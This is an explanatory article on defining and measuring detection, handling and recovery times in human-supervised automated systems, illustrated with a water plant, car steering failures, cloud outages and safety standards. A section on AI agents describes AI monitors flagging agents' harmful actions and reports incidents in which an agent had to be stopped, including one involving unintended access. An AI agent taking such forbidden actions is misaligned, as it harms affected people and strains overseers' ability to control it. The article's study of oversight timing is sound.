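# Specifying and measuring detection and recovery times for failures in human-machine systems

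## From the start of a failure to its repair

In a supervised automated system, a machine does the work while a person watches and can step in. Examples include an airliner on autopilot, a chemical plant with a control room, a car that steers itself while the driver watches the road, and a cloud service with an engineer on call. The person who watches is the supervisor, who may be an operator, pilot, driver, reviewer or on-call engineer. The harm from failures depends on how often they happen, how long they go unnoticed and how long people take to fix them. The last two are lengths of time that engineers can specify and measure.

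Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six things a supervisor does: plan the automatic operation, program the machine, monitor it, diagnose problems, intervene, and learn from experience. Monitoring, diagnosis and intervention must be done in limited time, and people are not especially good at them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers of industrial process control automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including watching for rare abnormalities and taking over when one appears, with skills that have faded from disuse. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

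*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Under this definition, oversight is more effective the more it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Time matters mostly for severity, because many failures do more harm the longer they last.

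Maintenance engineers contributed the practice of timing repairs. Process and vehicle safety engineers contributed the practice of comparing how long a response takes with the time available before a hazardous event. Human-factors researchers added the stages of a person's response, and software operations teams added the minute-by-minute record of an incident.

### Fault, error and failure

Specialists in dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though the words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. The distinction determines when to start timing detection and recovery. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal or external state that may lead to a failure.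 A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time without causing any error, and an error can disappear before it affects anything outside the system, for example when new data overwrite it.

The running example is an invented water plant, and all its numbers are illustrative. An automated controller reads a chlorine sensor and sets the speed of a dosing pump. The same sensor feeds an alarm, and one operator watches from a control room. Suppose an engineer typed a wrong scaling factor into a rarely used branch of the controller's program. The wrong factor is the fault. It has no effect until the program reaches that branch and calculates a dose that is too high. The wrong value in the controller's memory is the error. The plant fails when the pump runs at that value and too much chlorine enters the water.

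Google had a failure of this kind in June 2025. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), new code went out region by region, but the rollout never exercised the faulty part, which needed a particular policy change to trigger it. On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database. When the code processed those fields, the programs that depended on it went into a crash loop around the world. Google had added the code on May 29, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, so the fault had been dormant for two weeks. The onset is the moment the failure begins, whether or not anyone knows of it, which in this case was on June 12. Measuring from May 29 instead would add two weeks to the detection time of a failure that Google's engineers, by the company's account, began to triage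 within two minutes.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that the meanings of these words differ between standards and fields. Khlaaf adopts a definition of a fault as the manifestation of an error, so the error comes before the fault rather than after it.

The gap between a fault and its visible effect can be large in newer systems too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task by choosing tools and acting step by step. They took 95 failed runs from six systems and had a language model read each run in full and mark where the fault entered. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log already contained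 evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually did nothing about it. In 31% of the runs there was a warning that the work had gone off course, yet the wrong state remained afterward. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the annotator was a model. The 67% measures the window in which a check could have caught the error, but it is not a detection time in the sense defined below, since part of the gap may come before the failure itself.

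### The timeline of one failure

Back at the water plant, the controller starts overdosing chlorine at minute 0. That is the onset. The operator knows nothing yet.

The alarm sounds at minute 2, but the operator is busy with something else and notices it only at minute 4. Detection time runs from onset to the first correct signal that something is wrong, so here it is 2 minutes. Anyone who reports a detection time should add whether a machine or a person gave the signal. Otherwise, two honest reports of this event could give detection times of 2 and 4 minutes.

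From minute 4, the operator still has to work out what is wrong (for example, a bad sensor, a stuck valve or a real overdose) and weigh the possible responses. At minute 7 the operator decides to stop the pump, and it stops at minute 8. This is containment, the moment the failure stops adding harm. Handling time runs from onset to containment, and here it is 8 minutes.

The plant is now under control but it is not doing its job, since no chlorine at all is going into the water. Normal dosing resumes at minute 30. Recovery time runs from detection to restored normal service: minute 2 to minute 30, or 28 minutes. Detection time plus recovery time gives the failure's whole duration, 30 minutes. (Handling time overlaps with both. Adding 8 and 28 gives 36 minutes, which is the length of nothing.)

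Even at minute 30, some overdosed water may still be in a tank, and the wrong scaling factor is still in the program. Avižienis and colleagues point out that people usually correct such design faults offline, after service has been restored. The record therefore needs separate entries for restored service and repaired damage. An operator who restarts dosing without finding the fault may face the same failure again the next day.

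Whether the 8-minute handling time was short enough depends on the time limit, which runs from onset until harm would begin without any intervention. Here, the water would become unsafe at minute 12. The margin is the time limit minus the handling time, 12 − 8 = 4 minutes.

| Measure | Runs from | Runs to | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | onset (minute 0) | alarm (minute 2) | 2 minutes |
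| Handling time | onset (minute 0) | pump stopped (minute 8) | 8 minutes |
| Recovery time | alarm (minute 2) | normal dosing (minute 30) | 28 minutes |
| Time limit | onset (minute 0) | water unsafe if left alone (minute 12) | 12 minutes |
| Margin | pump stopped (minute 8) | water unsafe if left alone (minute 12) | 4 minutes |

The margin can be negative. If the diagnosis had taken the operator 5 minutes longer, the pump would have stopped at minute 13, the margin would have been −1 minute, and some unsafe water would have been in the pipes.

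Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a very similar timeline when they estimate how likely a reactor crew is to fail at a task. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* divides a person's response into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action, and adds coordination where several teams are involved. The analyst estimates the delay from the start of the event until the crew acknowledges the cue, and the "system time window" from the same start until action would no longer help. The time available is the window minus the delay. At the water plant the delay is 4 minutes. If the window equals the 12-minute time limit, the operator has 8 minutes available and uses 4 of them, from minute 4 to minute 8, which leaves the same 4-minute margin as before.

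The match is close but not exact. In the NRC's scheme, a person does the detecting, so detection would fall at minute 4 rather than minute 2. The NRC's window closes when action stops being useful, which may be well after harm begins. Stopping the pump at minute 13 would be too late to prevent harm but would still limit it.

Bainbridge's paper gives a rough test for whether a human should be in this loop at all. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. The water plant's 12-minute limit is long enough for manual shutdown by this test, though the 4-minute margin leaves little time for a slow diagnosis.

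Diagnosis can take up most of the time between the start of a failure and its repair. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, published a timeline (in UTC) of its November 18, 2025 outage. At 11:05 its engineers changed the permissions on a database. As a result, a file used by the company's bot-detection software doubled in size and exceeded a built-in limit, and the software that routes traffic began to fail. The first errors appeared in customers' traffic at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and people were investigating at 11:32.

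The engineers then mistakenly suspected an attack. The system produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page, which runs on someone else's infrastructure, went down by coincidence, and this strengthened their suspicion. A workaround reduced the impact at 13:05, but the timeline doesn't record confidence that the file was the trigger until 13:37. A correct file was in place across the network by 14:30, and the last services were back at 17:06.

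On these figures, the detection time was 3 minutes and the recovery time 5 hours and 35 minutes. The handling time was 3 hours and 2 minutes if 14:30 counts as containment, though some customers had trouble logging in for a while afterward. An alarm at the moment of onset would have shortened the 338-minute outage by 3 minutes. A signal that pointed to the right file might have saved an hour or two. The figures also depend on which start time is used. In the opening of the same post, the outage begins at 11:20, which would make the detection time 11 minutes.

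### Failures that no monitor picks up

The water plant's alarm worked because the sensor was sound. Suppose instead that the scaling factor is correct but the sensor has drifted and reads too low. The controller adds chlorine until the reading is back at its target. The alarm depends on the same sensor, so it doesn't go off, and every number on the operator's screen looks normal while the water gets worse. This is a silent failure, one that none of the installed monitors can distinguish from normal operation. Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983, in which an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by correcting against it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control.

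Some of the older literature uses "silent failure" differently. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure in which the system delivers no service at all, such as when a computer on a network stops sending messages. Such failures are often easy to notice. Their term "unsignaled failure" is closer to the sense used here.

A silent failure still has an onset and a time limit. Its detection time depends on something outside the installed monitors, such as a laboratory sample or a customer's complaint, and may be hours or weeks.

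### Why duration matters beside frequency

A rare failure can do more harm than a frequent one if it lasts longer. Two failures at the water plant show this, again with illustrative numbers. The first is the overdose with the working alarm. Say it happens once a week, and the operator stops the pump at minute 8 every time. Over a year that makes 52 failures and 416 minutes of overdosing, but each failure ends within the 12-minute time limit, so nobody receives unsafe water. The second is the drifting sensor. Say it happens once a year, has the same time limit, and goes on for 6 hours before a laboratory sample exposes it and the operator stops the pump. That makes 360 minutes of overdosing, of which 348 fall after the time limit.

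The drifting sensor accounts for fewer than 2% of the plant's failures and for all of its unsafe water. An engineer who looked only at the failure count would spend the year on the wrong problem. (The weekly failure is still worth fixing. It needs the operator to be prompt 52 times in a row.)

To convert those 348 minutes into an amount of harm, we need to know how much harm a failure does per unit of time while it is past its time limit and not contained. Harm might be measured in money or in the number of people who drink the water.

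Much of the testing of AI systems does not measure time. An accuracy benchmark, for example, scores a system by the share of a fixed set of tasks it gets right. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) lists precision, recall and similar scores as the traditional measures of performance in machine learning, and proposes adding measures from reliability engineering, including the failure rate and the mean time between failures. Those two measures describe how often a system fails, so the length of each failure has to be measured separately.

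Data on detection and recovery times usually come from tests or operating records. In a test, engineers can use a planted failure, a fault introduced on purpose to see whether and how fast a person or system detects it. Because they choose when to introduce the fault, they know its onset exactly, which people investigating a real failure often do not. Operating records contain real failures, but some end before the recovery does. If the water plant's log had ended at minute 20, with the pump still off, an analyst would know only that the recovery time was longer than 18 minutes. This is a censored observation, a case whose final time is unknown because it was still open when recording stopped or the trial ended. Leaving such cases out makes recovery look faster than it is, because the slowest recoveries are the most likely to be unfinished when the log ends.

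## Choosing the events that start and stop each clock

A car engineer, a refinery engineer and a software engineer could time the same overdose at the water plant and get different but correct numbers, because their fields start and stop the clock at different events. Anyone who compares two reported times, or writes one into a contract, first has to find out which events started and stopped the clock.

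In the illustrative example, the overdose starts at minute 0, the alarm sounds at minute 2, the operator notices it at minute 4, the pump stops at minute 8, and normal dosing returns at minute 30. Without intervention, the water would become unsafe at minute 12.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It has four intervals, which the engineer nvdungx, in *ISO26262*, sets out roughly as follows:

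- The fault detection time interval runs from the occurrence of a fault to its detection.
- The fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the system reaches a safe state.
- The fault handling time interval is the sum of those two.
- The fault tolerant time interval is the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, if no safety mechanism acts.

The handling interval must be shorter than the tolerant interval. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) points out that this gets harder when a function is spread over many components, because each one adds delay.

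At the water plant the four values are 2, 6, 8 and 12 minutes. This assumes that stopping the pump puts the plant in a safe state, which is true only while no untreated water reaches customers. The first, third and fourth values match the plant's detection time, handling time and time limit, but the match depends on where we start and end the intervals.

The ISO intervals begin at a fault, while onset is the beginning of a failure. Read literally, this means a programming mistake would start the clock in the factory, and the fault tolerant interval could end before the car was sold. Engineers can avoid this problem by specifying which level of the system the fault belongs to. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) explains that a failure of a component is a fault of the "item", meaning the system or systems that carry out a function of the vehicle. By the same logic, a wrong dose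 command is a failure of the plant's controller and a fault of the dosing system as a whole, so the clock starts at minute 0 if engineers count faults at the level of the dosing system.

The other endpoint is a hazardous event, which may come before any harm. According to ISO's guidelines, a hazard need not lead to an accident, since that depends on whether people are exposed to it and can control the outcome. Likewise, nobody at the water plant is hurt at minute 12 unless they drink the water, so treating minute 12 as the start of harm is cautious.

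Authors also use the same name for tolerant intervals that end at different events. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) ends the interval when the system violates a safety goal. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which applies the intervals to networks of connected devices, ends it at a possible failure. If the water plant's safety goal set a chlorine limit below the unsafe level, the plant would violate the goal before minute 12, and an interval ending at the violation would be shorter.

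Even when people agree on the end event, they still have to decide when it happened. According to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, carmakers can record the time of a fault definitively but rely on subjective judgment to decide when the hazardous event starts. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed, acceleration and road conditions. The hazardous event begins when the score passes a threshold, which engineers still have to choose for each combination of malfunction and driving situation. Two analysts with the same data and threshold would then get the same time.

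A detection interval can also be either a worst case or a measured time. In a safety manual for its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2023) expands FDTI as "Fault Diagnostic Test Time Interval" and defines it as the maximum time a safety mechanism will take to detect a fault. Some of these mechanisms are periodic checks. A fault that appears just after one check isn't detected until the next, so the worst case is much longer than the typical case.

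The ISO intervals are also used in computer security. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) starts the detection interval at the beginning of an attack and the reaction interval at the incident report. Any delay between detection and the report belongs to neither interval. The paper also times one part of the reaction, a round trip to a remote server, until the vehicle's software receives the server's response. The vehicle has not yet acted on the response at that point, so this figure alone would understate the reaction time.

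### Process plants

Engineers in chemical plants and refineries use the term "process safety time" for something close to the fault tolerant time interval. The term has two definitions, which differ in when the interval ends.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, starts the process safety time at a failure that could lead to a hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes part 4 of the standard as ending it at the time "by which action has to be completed" to prevent that event. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, ends it at the hazardous event itself, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017). Citing "IEC 61508" alone doesn't specify which end point is meant, because EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* attributes the later one to part 2 of that standard.

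The two definitions give the same number only if the process responds to the action at once. Suppose that in the water plant example the chlorine level kept rising for a minute after the pump stopped. The operator would then have to stop the pump by minute 11 to keep the water safe at minute 12. The process safety time would be 11 minutes under the first definition and 12 under the second. An operator who treated 12 minutes as the deadline for stopping the pump could stop it a minute too late.

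Under either definition, process safety time starts at the failure, so the operator never has all of it to respond. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) splits process safety time at the trip point, the reading at which the automatic protection is set to act. The time to trip runs from the initiating failure until the process reaches that point, and the rest is the available response time. If the water plant's alarm goes off exactly at its set point, the time to trip is 2 minutes and 10 minutes remain to respond.

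Primatech notes that process safety time is a property of the process only. A better alarm at the water plant would leave the 12 minutes unchanged, but the operator would get more of them. (How engineers work out the 12 minutes in the first place is a separate question, which starts from the hazard.)

### The several meanings of MTTR

Maintenance and software teams usually report averages over many failures. Mean time to detect is commonly the average time from a failure's onset to the first alert, and mean time to acknowledge is the average time from that alert until a person responds. For the single overdose at the water plant, each of these intervals is 2 minutes.

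The third common average is MTTR, whose last letter can stand for repair, recovery, restoration, response or resolution. The International Electrotechnical Commission has tried to fix the meaning as restoration. In Electropedia, its online vocabulary, the entry *mean time to restoration* (2015) gives MTTR as the preferred abbreviation and marks "mean time to repair" and "mean time to recovery" as deprecated. A note in the entry adds that the 1990 vocabulary treated recovery as a synonym for restoration, although the two are not the same.

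Restoration time can include the time before anyone knew about the failure. IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time to Restoration*, which reproduces the definition in an ISO technical report on safety systems, adds the time to detect the failure, the time before the repair starts, the time to do the repair, and the time before the component is available for use again. AIChE's glossary entry *repair time* also counts detection in MTTR. But Goble writes in *HP Automation Safety* that many reliability engineers who trained before IEC 61508 know MTTR as mean time to repair, and naturally think of just the time it takes to repair something.

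The water plant's one failure gives these values, all illustrative:

| What MTTR stands for | Runs from | Runs to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration, with detection included | onset (minute 0) | normal dosing (minute 30) | 30 minutes |
| Recovery, counted from the alarm | alarm (minute 2) | normal dosing (minute 30) | 28 minutes |
| Repair, if work began when the pump stopped | pump stopped (minute 8) | normal dosing (minute 30) | 22 minutes |
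| Response, counted from the alarm | alarm (minute 2) | pump stopped (minute 8) | 6 minutes |
| Resolution, counted until the program is correct | onset (minute 0) | scaling factor corrected | still open |

A supplier who promised an MTTR of under 25 minutes would have kept the promise only if the R meant repair, not recovery. The contract should state which events start and stop the clock instead of using the abbreviation.

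The same ISO report has a measure similar to the 6-minute figure. *Mean Time to Safe State*, as listed in the IADC Lexicon, runs from the detection of a dangerous failure in a safety system until the installation it protects is in a safe state. The entry's example is a process that takes 8 hours to shut down. After the shutdown the fault is no longer dangerous, so analysts can leave the rest of the repair out of the risk calculation. The distinction is also useful outside safety systems. At the water plant, the town lost some service in the 22 minutes after the pump stopped, but no more water was overdosed. An average that runs to minute 30 mixes this period with the dangerous one before it.

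### AI agents

AI companies now run large numbers of AI agents internally, with other AI systems monitoring them and people reviewing a small share of what the monitors flag. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a measure for this arrangement that they call "time-to-review-and-patch". The authors work mostly at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, and they want governments to be able to see how long companies take to deal with an agent's harmful actions. Their measure is the sum of three lags:

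1. from the agent's action to the monitor's flag;
2. from the flag to a person's review;
3. from the review to mitigation.

If the agent's action is the onset and mitigation means stopping the agent, the three lags add up to handling time. At the water plant, the lags would be 2, 2 and 4 minutes.

The paper illustrates the lags with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours later. The quoted wording doesn't make clear whether the 2.5 hours began at the behavior, the flag or the review. The total delay is about 150 minutes if they began at the behavior and 168 if they began at the review. In either case, at least 90% of the delay came after detection, and a faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes.

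Pistillo and colleagues are not entirely consistent about when their measure starts. They describe it as the time people take to review and mitigate an issue once a monitor has flagged it, which would exclude the first lag, but their proposed sum includes it. The difference is at most 15 minutes for the OpenAI incident and could be days for a monitor that reads transcripts in weekly batches.

The third lag ends at mitigation, which also needs a definition. It could mean that the company stopped the agent, undid what the agent had done, or fixed the weakness that had allowed it. In the OpenAI example, mitigation means stopping the run, which is containment. A company that counted until it had fixed the weakness would report a longer time for the same response.

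In a statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic says people nearly always review a transcript within a week of the agent producing it, and take only a few days when a deployment is new. That interval combines the first two lags, so the matching OpenAI figure is the 18 minutes from action to review, not the 3 minutes from flag to review. Even so, Anthropic's figure is a near-maximum for many reviews and OpenAI's comes from a single incident, so the two don't show which company reviews faster.

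The table puts the main intervals from each field on the water plant's timeline. All values are illustrative.

| Field | Interval | Stretch of the timeline | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Fault detection time interval | onset to alarm | 2 minutes |
| Road vehicles | Fault reaction time interval | alarm to pump stopped | 6 minutes |
| Road vehicles | Fault handling time interval | onset to pump stopped | 8 minutes |
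| Road vehicles | Fault tolerant time interval | onset to unsafe water | 12 minutes |
| Process plants | Process safety time | onset to unsafe water | 12 minutes |
| Process plants | Available response time | alarm to unsafe water | 10 minutes |
| Software operations | Mean time to detect | onset to alarm | 2 minutes |
| Software operations | Mean time to acknowledge | alarm to operator noticing | 2 minutes |
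| AI agents | Action to flag | onset to alarm | 2 minutes |
| AI agents | Flag to review | alarm to operator noticing | 2 minutes |
| AI agents | Review to mitigation | operator noticing to pump stopped | 4 minutes |

### When the failure began

Logs usually record the stop events, but investigators often have to reconstruct the start because nobody was watching when it happened. Cloudflare's account of its November 2025 outage gave two start times 8 minutes apart.

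Gradual failures have the hardest starts to date. The water plant's drifting chlorine sensor, for example, is slightly wrong long before the error matters. Different analysts might date the failure's onset to the first measurable drift, the first dose outside the permitted range, or the moment the water became unsafe. The last is a bad choice because it makes the time limit zero by definition. The second works better, since a failure is a departure from correct service and the permitted range defines correct service. It requires the plant to write the range down beforehand, much as Jones and colleagues want engineers to set a threshold for the hazardous event.

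Often no record shows when a failure began. If the last good laboratory sample was on Monday and the first bad one was on Thursday, the failure began sometime between them, and the record should give both dates. Recording only Thursday as the start sets the detection time to zero, even though the failure may have gone undetected for up to three days.

When an agent acts over days or weeks, a small first breach may lead to larger ones, which makes it harder to choose when the clock starts. An investigator could defensibly start it at the first forbidden action, to measure how long the company had to stop the whole sequence, or at the first action that affected someone outside the company, to measure how long that person was exposed. An investigator who has both dates should report both.

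### Who has to know

The water plant has one operator and one alarm, so its detection time can end only at minute 2 or minute 4. In a large organization, somebody may notice a problem weeks before the people who could stop it hear about it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the first unintended access came on May 26, one team noticed in late May, OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and the decisive alert came on July 19. The detection time is a few days if the clock stops when the first person notices, 40 days if it stops when the security incident is opened, and 54 days if it stops at the decisive alert.

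The rule that stops the clock when the first person notices the failure makes the company look best, and it is also the closest to the definition of detection time. Changing the definition to get a longer time would hide whether the delay came before anyone noticed, which calls for better monitoring, or afterward, which calls for better communication between teams. It is better to keep the definition and also record when the information reached someone with the authority and the means to stop the system. At the water plant that is minute 4, because the operator can stop the pump without asking anyone.

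Human detection also depends on recognizing the failure. If an operator sees the chlorine alarm, takes it for a false alarm and silences it, the machine's detection time is still 2 minutes because the alarm was correct. But the person's clock should keep running because the operator has not detected the failure. The same applies to a team that sees one odd event and files it as a minor bug.

### Reporting deadlines are a different clock

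Some laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the government. California's SB 53 requires incident reports within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The clock for a reporting deadline stops when the report reaches the authorities, whether or not anyone has contained the failure. A company can contain a failure in 8 minutes and still miss the deadline because nobody sent the report.

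A deadline in days is of little use without the event that starts the count, which a developer has to take from the wording of the statute in force. The OpenAI dates show how much the start event can matter, leaving aside whether any law required a report in that case. A 15-day deadline would have ended on June 10 if counted from the first unintended access, before OpenAI had opened a security incident, and on August 3 if counted from the decisive alert. If a law starts its clock when the developer learns of an incident, slow detection also postpones the deadline, so the developer can meet it however long detection took.

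### A template for specifying a time

A specification needs to include the start and stop events and who or what observes them. It should also name the clock. If the timestamps in the pump's log and the alarm's log at the water plant were out of step by a minute, the measured handling time could be 7 or 9 minutes, and the 4-minute margin could be measured as 5 or 3.

The choice of statistic can hide the failures that cause the harm. In one year, the water plant had 52 prompt stops and one 6-hour sensor failure. The mean handling time was 14.6 minutes, above the 12-minute limit, even though all 52 stops ended well within it. A percentile is more informative because it gives the share of cases that finished in time, but the plant would meet a target of "98% within 12 minutes" even though the sensor failure produced all the unsafe water. The specification should therefore set a percentile for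 each type of failure and list the longest cases separately.

Safety engineers prefer a calculated maximum time for fully automatic responses. Analog Devices quotes a standard for industrial networks that allows measurements only as a plausibility check on the worst-case calculation. Nobody can calculate a maximum for a person who may be busy elsewhere, so a percentile is the practical choice when the response depends on a supervisor.

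Finally, the specification has to cover failures that nobody detects. If nobody had found the drifting sensor, the plant's records would have shown 52 failures and a mean handling time of 8 minutes, a better result than the plant got by finding it. Engineers can count every miss in a test with planted failures, but in operation they can count only the failures that someone eventually found, and the specification should state this limit.

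| Field | What to write | Example: handling time at the water plant (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Start event | An observable event, and the level of the system it belongs to | The dose leaving the pump first exceeds the permitted range |
| Stop event | An observable event, with "repaired" or "mitigated" spelled out | The pump's speed reaches zero |
| Observer | The machine or person whose observation counts | A separate flow meter for the start, the pump's own speed sensor for the stop |
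| Clock source | One clock, or several that staff keep synchronized | The control-room server's clock for both events |
| Percentile | The share of cases and the limit, for each type of failure | 95% of overdoses within 12 minutes, with every longer case listed |
| Cases never detected | How they enter the total | Each planted overdose that nobody stops counts as over the limit |

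## Deriving the time limit from the hazard

The water plant's 12-minute time limit came with the example. Engineers working on a real system have to derive it, roughly in this order:

1. Name the hazardous event precisely enough for two people to agree on when it begins.
2. List the operating situations in which the failure could lead to that event, including the worst credible one.
3. For each situation, calculate how long the event takes to arrive if nobody and nothing intervenes.
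4. Take the shortest of these times as the time limit.
5. Divide the limit among sensing, confirmation, decision and action, and keep some of it spare.

ISO 26262 requires carmakers to find the limit and divide it up but gives them very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). The paper describes a process covering all of safety development, from finding the timing constraints to writing the requirements that enforce them. Spreading the work out makes sense because engineers can't finish step 5 until they know how much delay the chosen components add, and the answer may force them to change the design.

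For step 2, it helps to split the limit, as nvdungx does, into the time a fault needs to affect the vehicle's behavior, which depends on the design, and the time until some situation makes that behavior hazardous. A broken turn signal, for example, does no harm until the driver changes lanes. For the worst case, the analyst should assume that the driver is about to change lanes.

### A steering failure on a curve

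In *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020) analyzed a self-driving car whose automatic steering stops working on a curve. The hazardous event is the car leaving its lane, and they chose expressways because this does the most harm there. When the steering motor stops, the forces on the tires pull the wheels back to center, so the car goes straight instead of following the curve.

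The time this takes depends on the radius of the curve R, the car's speed, and the gap g between the side of the car and the white line. After the car has gone a distance d in a straight line, the lane has moved sideways by about d²/2R, so the car reaches the line when d = √(2Rg). On a curve with a radius of 380 m, the gap is 0.88 m and d is about 25.9 m. The paper's figure is 23.63 m, which matches if the car's front corner is about 2.3 m ahead of its center. At 100 km/h, the car covers that distance in 0.85 seconds. Adding 0.14 seconds before the car begins to leave its path gives a time limit of 0.99 seconds. (Mammar, Netto and Glaser (2006) define a similar quantity, time to line crossing, as the time a driver has before the car crosses any lane boundary.)

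A backup system can't use all of the 0.99 seconds, because the car needs about half a second to settle once the steering works again.

| Curve radius | Speed | Time limit | Left after 0.5 s to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m | 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 0.49 s |
| 230 m | 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 0.41 s |
| 88 m | 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 0.24 s |

The slowest road gives the shortest limit because its curve is tight. An engineer who assumed the fastest road was the worst case would have allowed the backup about twice as much time as it had.

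Kaihara and colleagues designed their system to meet the 0.24-second limit. A second control unit runs the same calculations in step with the main one. If the main unit fails, the system detects the failure and switches to the second unit within 10 milliseconds (ms). When they deliberately caused failures in a simulator and in a real car, the car's path didn't change.

They also used the simulator to check the formula. The simulated limits were longer than the formula's on all three expressway curves, at 1.08, 1.06 and 1.03 seconds. On a street corner with a 15 m radius, taken at 20 km/h, the formula gave 0.59 seconds and the simulator 1.23. The formula assumes that the steering returns to center instantly, but at the corner the car left its lane before the steering reached center. The error is on the safe side, since a designer using the formula would build a faster system than necessary.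 But it also changes the ranking of the four roads, because the street corner has the shortest limit by the formula and the longest in the simulator.

### Agreeing on where the hazardous event begins

A car has clearly left its lane when it crosses the white line. It is harder to decide how far a parked truck can creep forward before the movement becomes a hazardous event, and the manufacturer and its suppliers may disagree on the distance.

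*Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Awowede and colleagues, 2021) suggests deriving the time limit from a "risk threshold", the acceptable distance a truck travels because of a malfunction. Engineers pick a malfunction and a hazardous event from their hazard analysis, design a vehicle test that simulates the hazard, set the threshold, and use the measured motion to convert the distance into a time. The paper applies this method to unintended acceleration, unintended motion, unintended direction and increased stopping distance.

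Suppose a stationary truck starts to accelerate by itself at 1 m/s². If the parties accept half a meter of travel, the time limit is √(2 × 0.5 / 1) = 1 second. If one of them accepts only a quarter of a meter, the limit is 0.71 seconds. Somebody still has to choose the distance, but people can picture a difference of a quarter of a meter more easily than they can judge a difference of 0.29 seconds.

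In the 2024 paper that introduced the 0-to-100 hazard score, Jones and colleagues also provided an extensive catalog of driving situations and a set of descriptions of what the hazard leads to, such as a side collision or hitting a pedestrian. They used dash-camera recordings and simulation data to measure the time from an injected fault until the score passed its threshold. The shortest interval for each hazard becomes the time limit.

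### Dividing up the limit

eeNews Europe's *Functional Safety* has a small example with a person in it, a powered driver's seat that starts moving by itself on the road. An analysis of the seat's motion gave a limit of 3 seconds. The article allows up to 0.3 seconds for the electronics to treat a broken switch as a command, 1 second for the driver's shock, and 1 second for the driver to find and press the button for the opposite direction. That makes 2.3 seconds. The seat has to be in a safe state by 2.5 seconds, so the button press has 0.2 seconds to take effect, and half a second of the limit stays spare.

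In automatic systems, the sensing is often a periodic self-test. Suppose a controller tests itself every 100 ms and needs three failed tests in a row to confirm a fault, so that one glitch doesn't stop the machine. Detection takes about 200 ms if the fault appears just before a test, and about 300 ms if it appears just after one, because the first failed test then comes 100 ms later. Faults are equally likely to appear at any point between tests, so the average is 250 ms. In general, with a test every T and n failures in a row needed, detection takes between (n − 1)T and nT.

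If the system then needs 150 ms to react, the whole response takes 350 to 450 ms, and the worst case fits a 500 ms time limit with 50 ms to spare. This assumes that every test catches the fault after it occurs. An intermittent fault that lets every third test pass would keep resetting the count, and the controller would never confirm it.

If the time limit were 420 ms, the average response of 400 ms would still fit, but the response would be too late for the 30% of faults that take more than 270 ms to detect. These faults differ from the others only in when they began in the test cycle. The worst-case response therefore has to fit within the limit. EEMUA likewise notes that a safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. Testing every 80 ms would reduce the worst case to 390 ms. Confirming a fault after two failed tests would reduce it to 350 ms but would cause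 more false alarms.

Köhler and Bertsche explain in *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses* that ISO 26262 does not let engineers count a safety measure at all if its handling time exceeds the limit. Some tests can't easily meet that condition. For example, measuring the internal resistance of a car battery requires a large pulse of current, which usually occurs only when the engine starts, but the driver may be able to tolerate a loss of steering assistance for only 100 ms.

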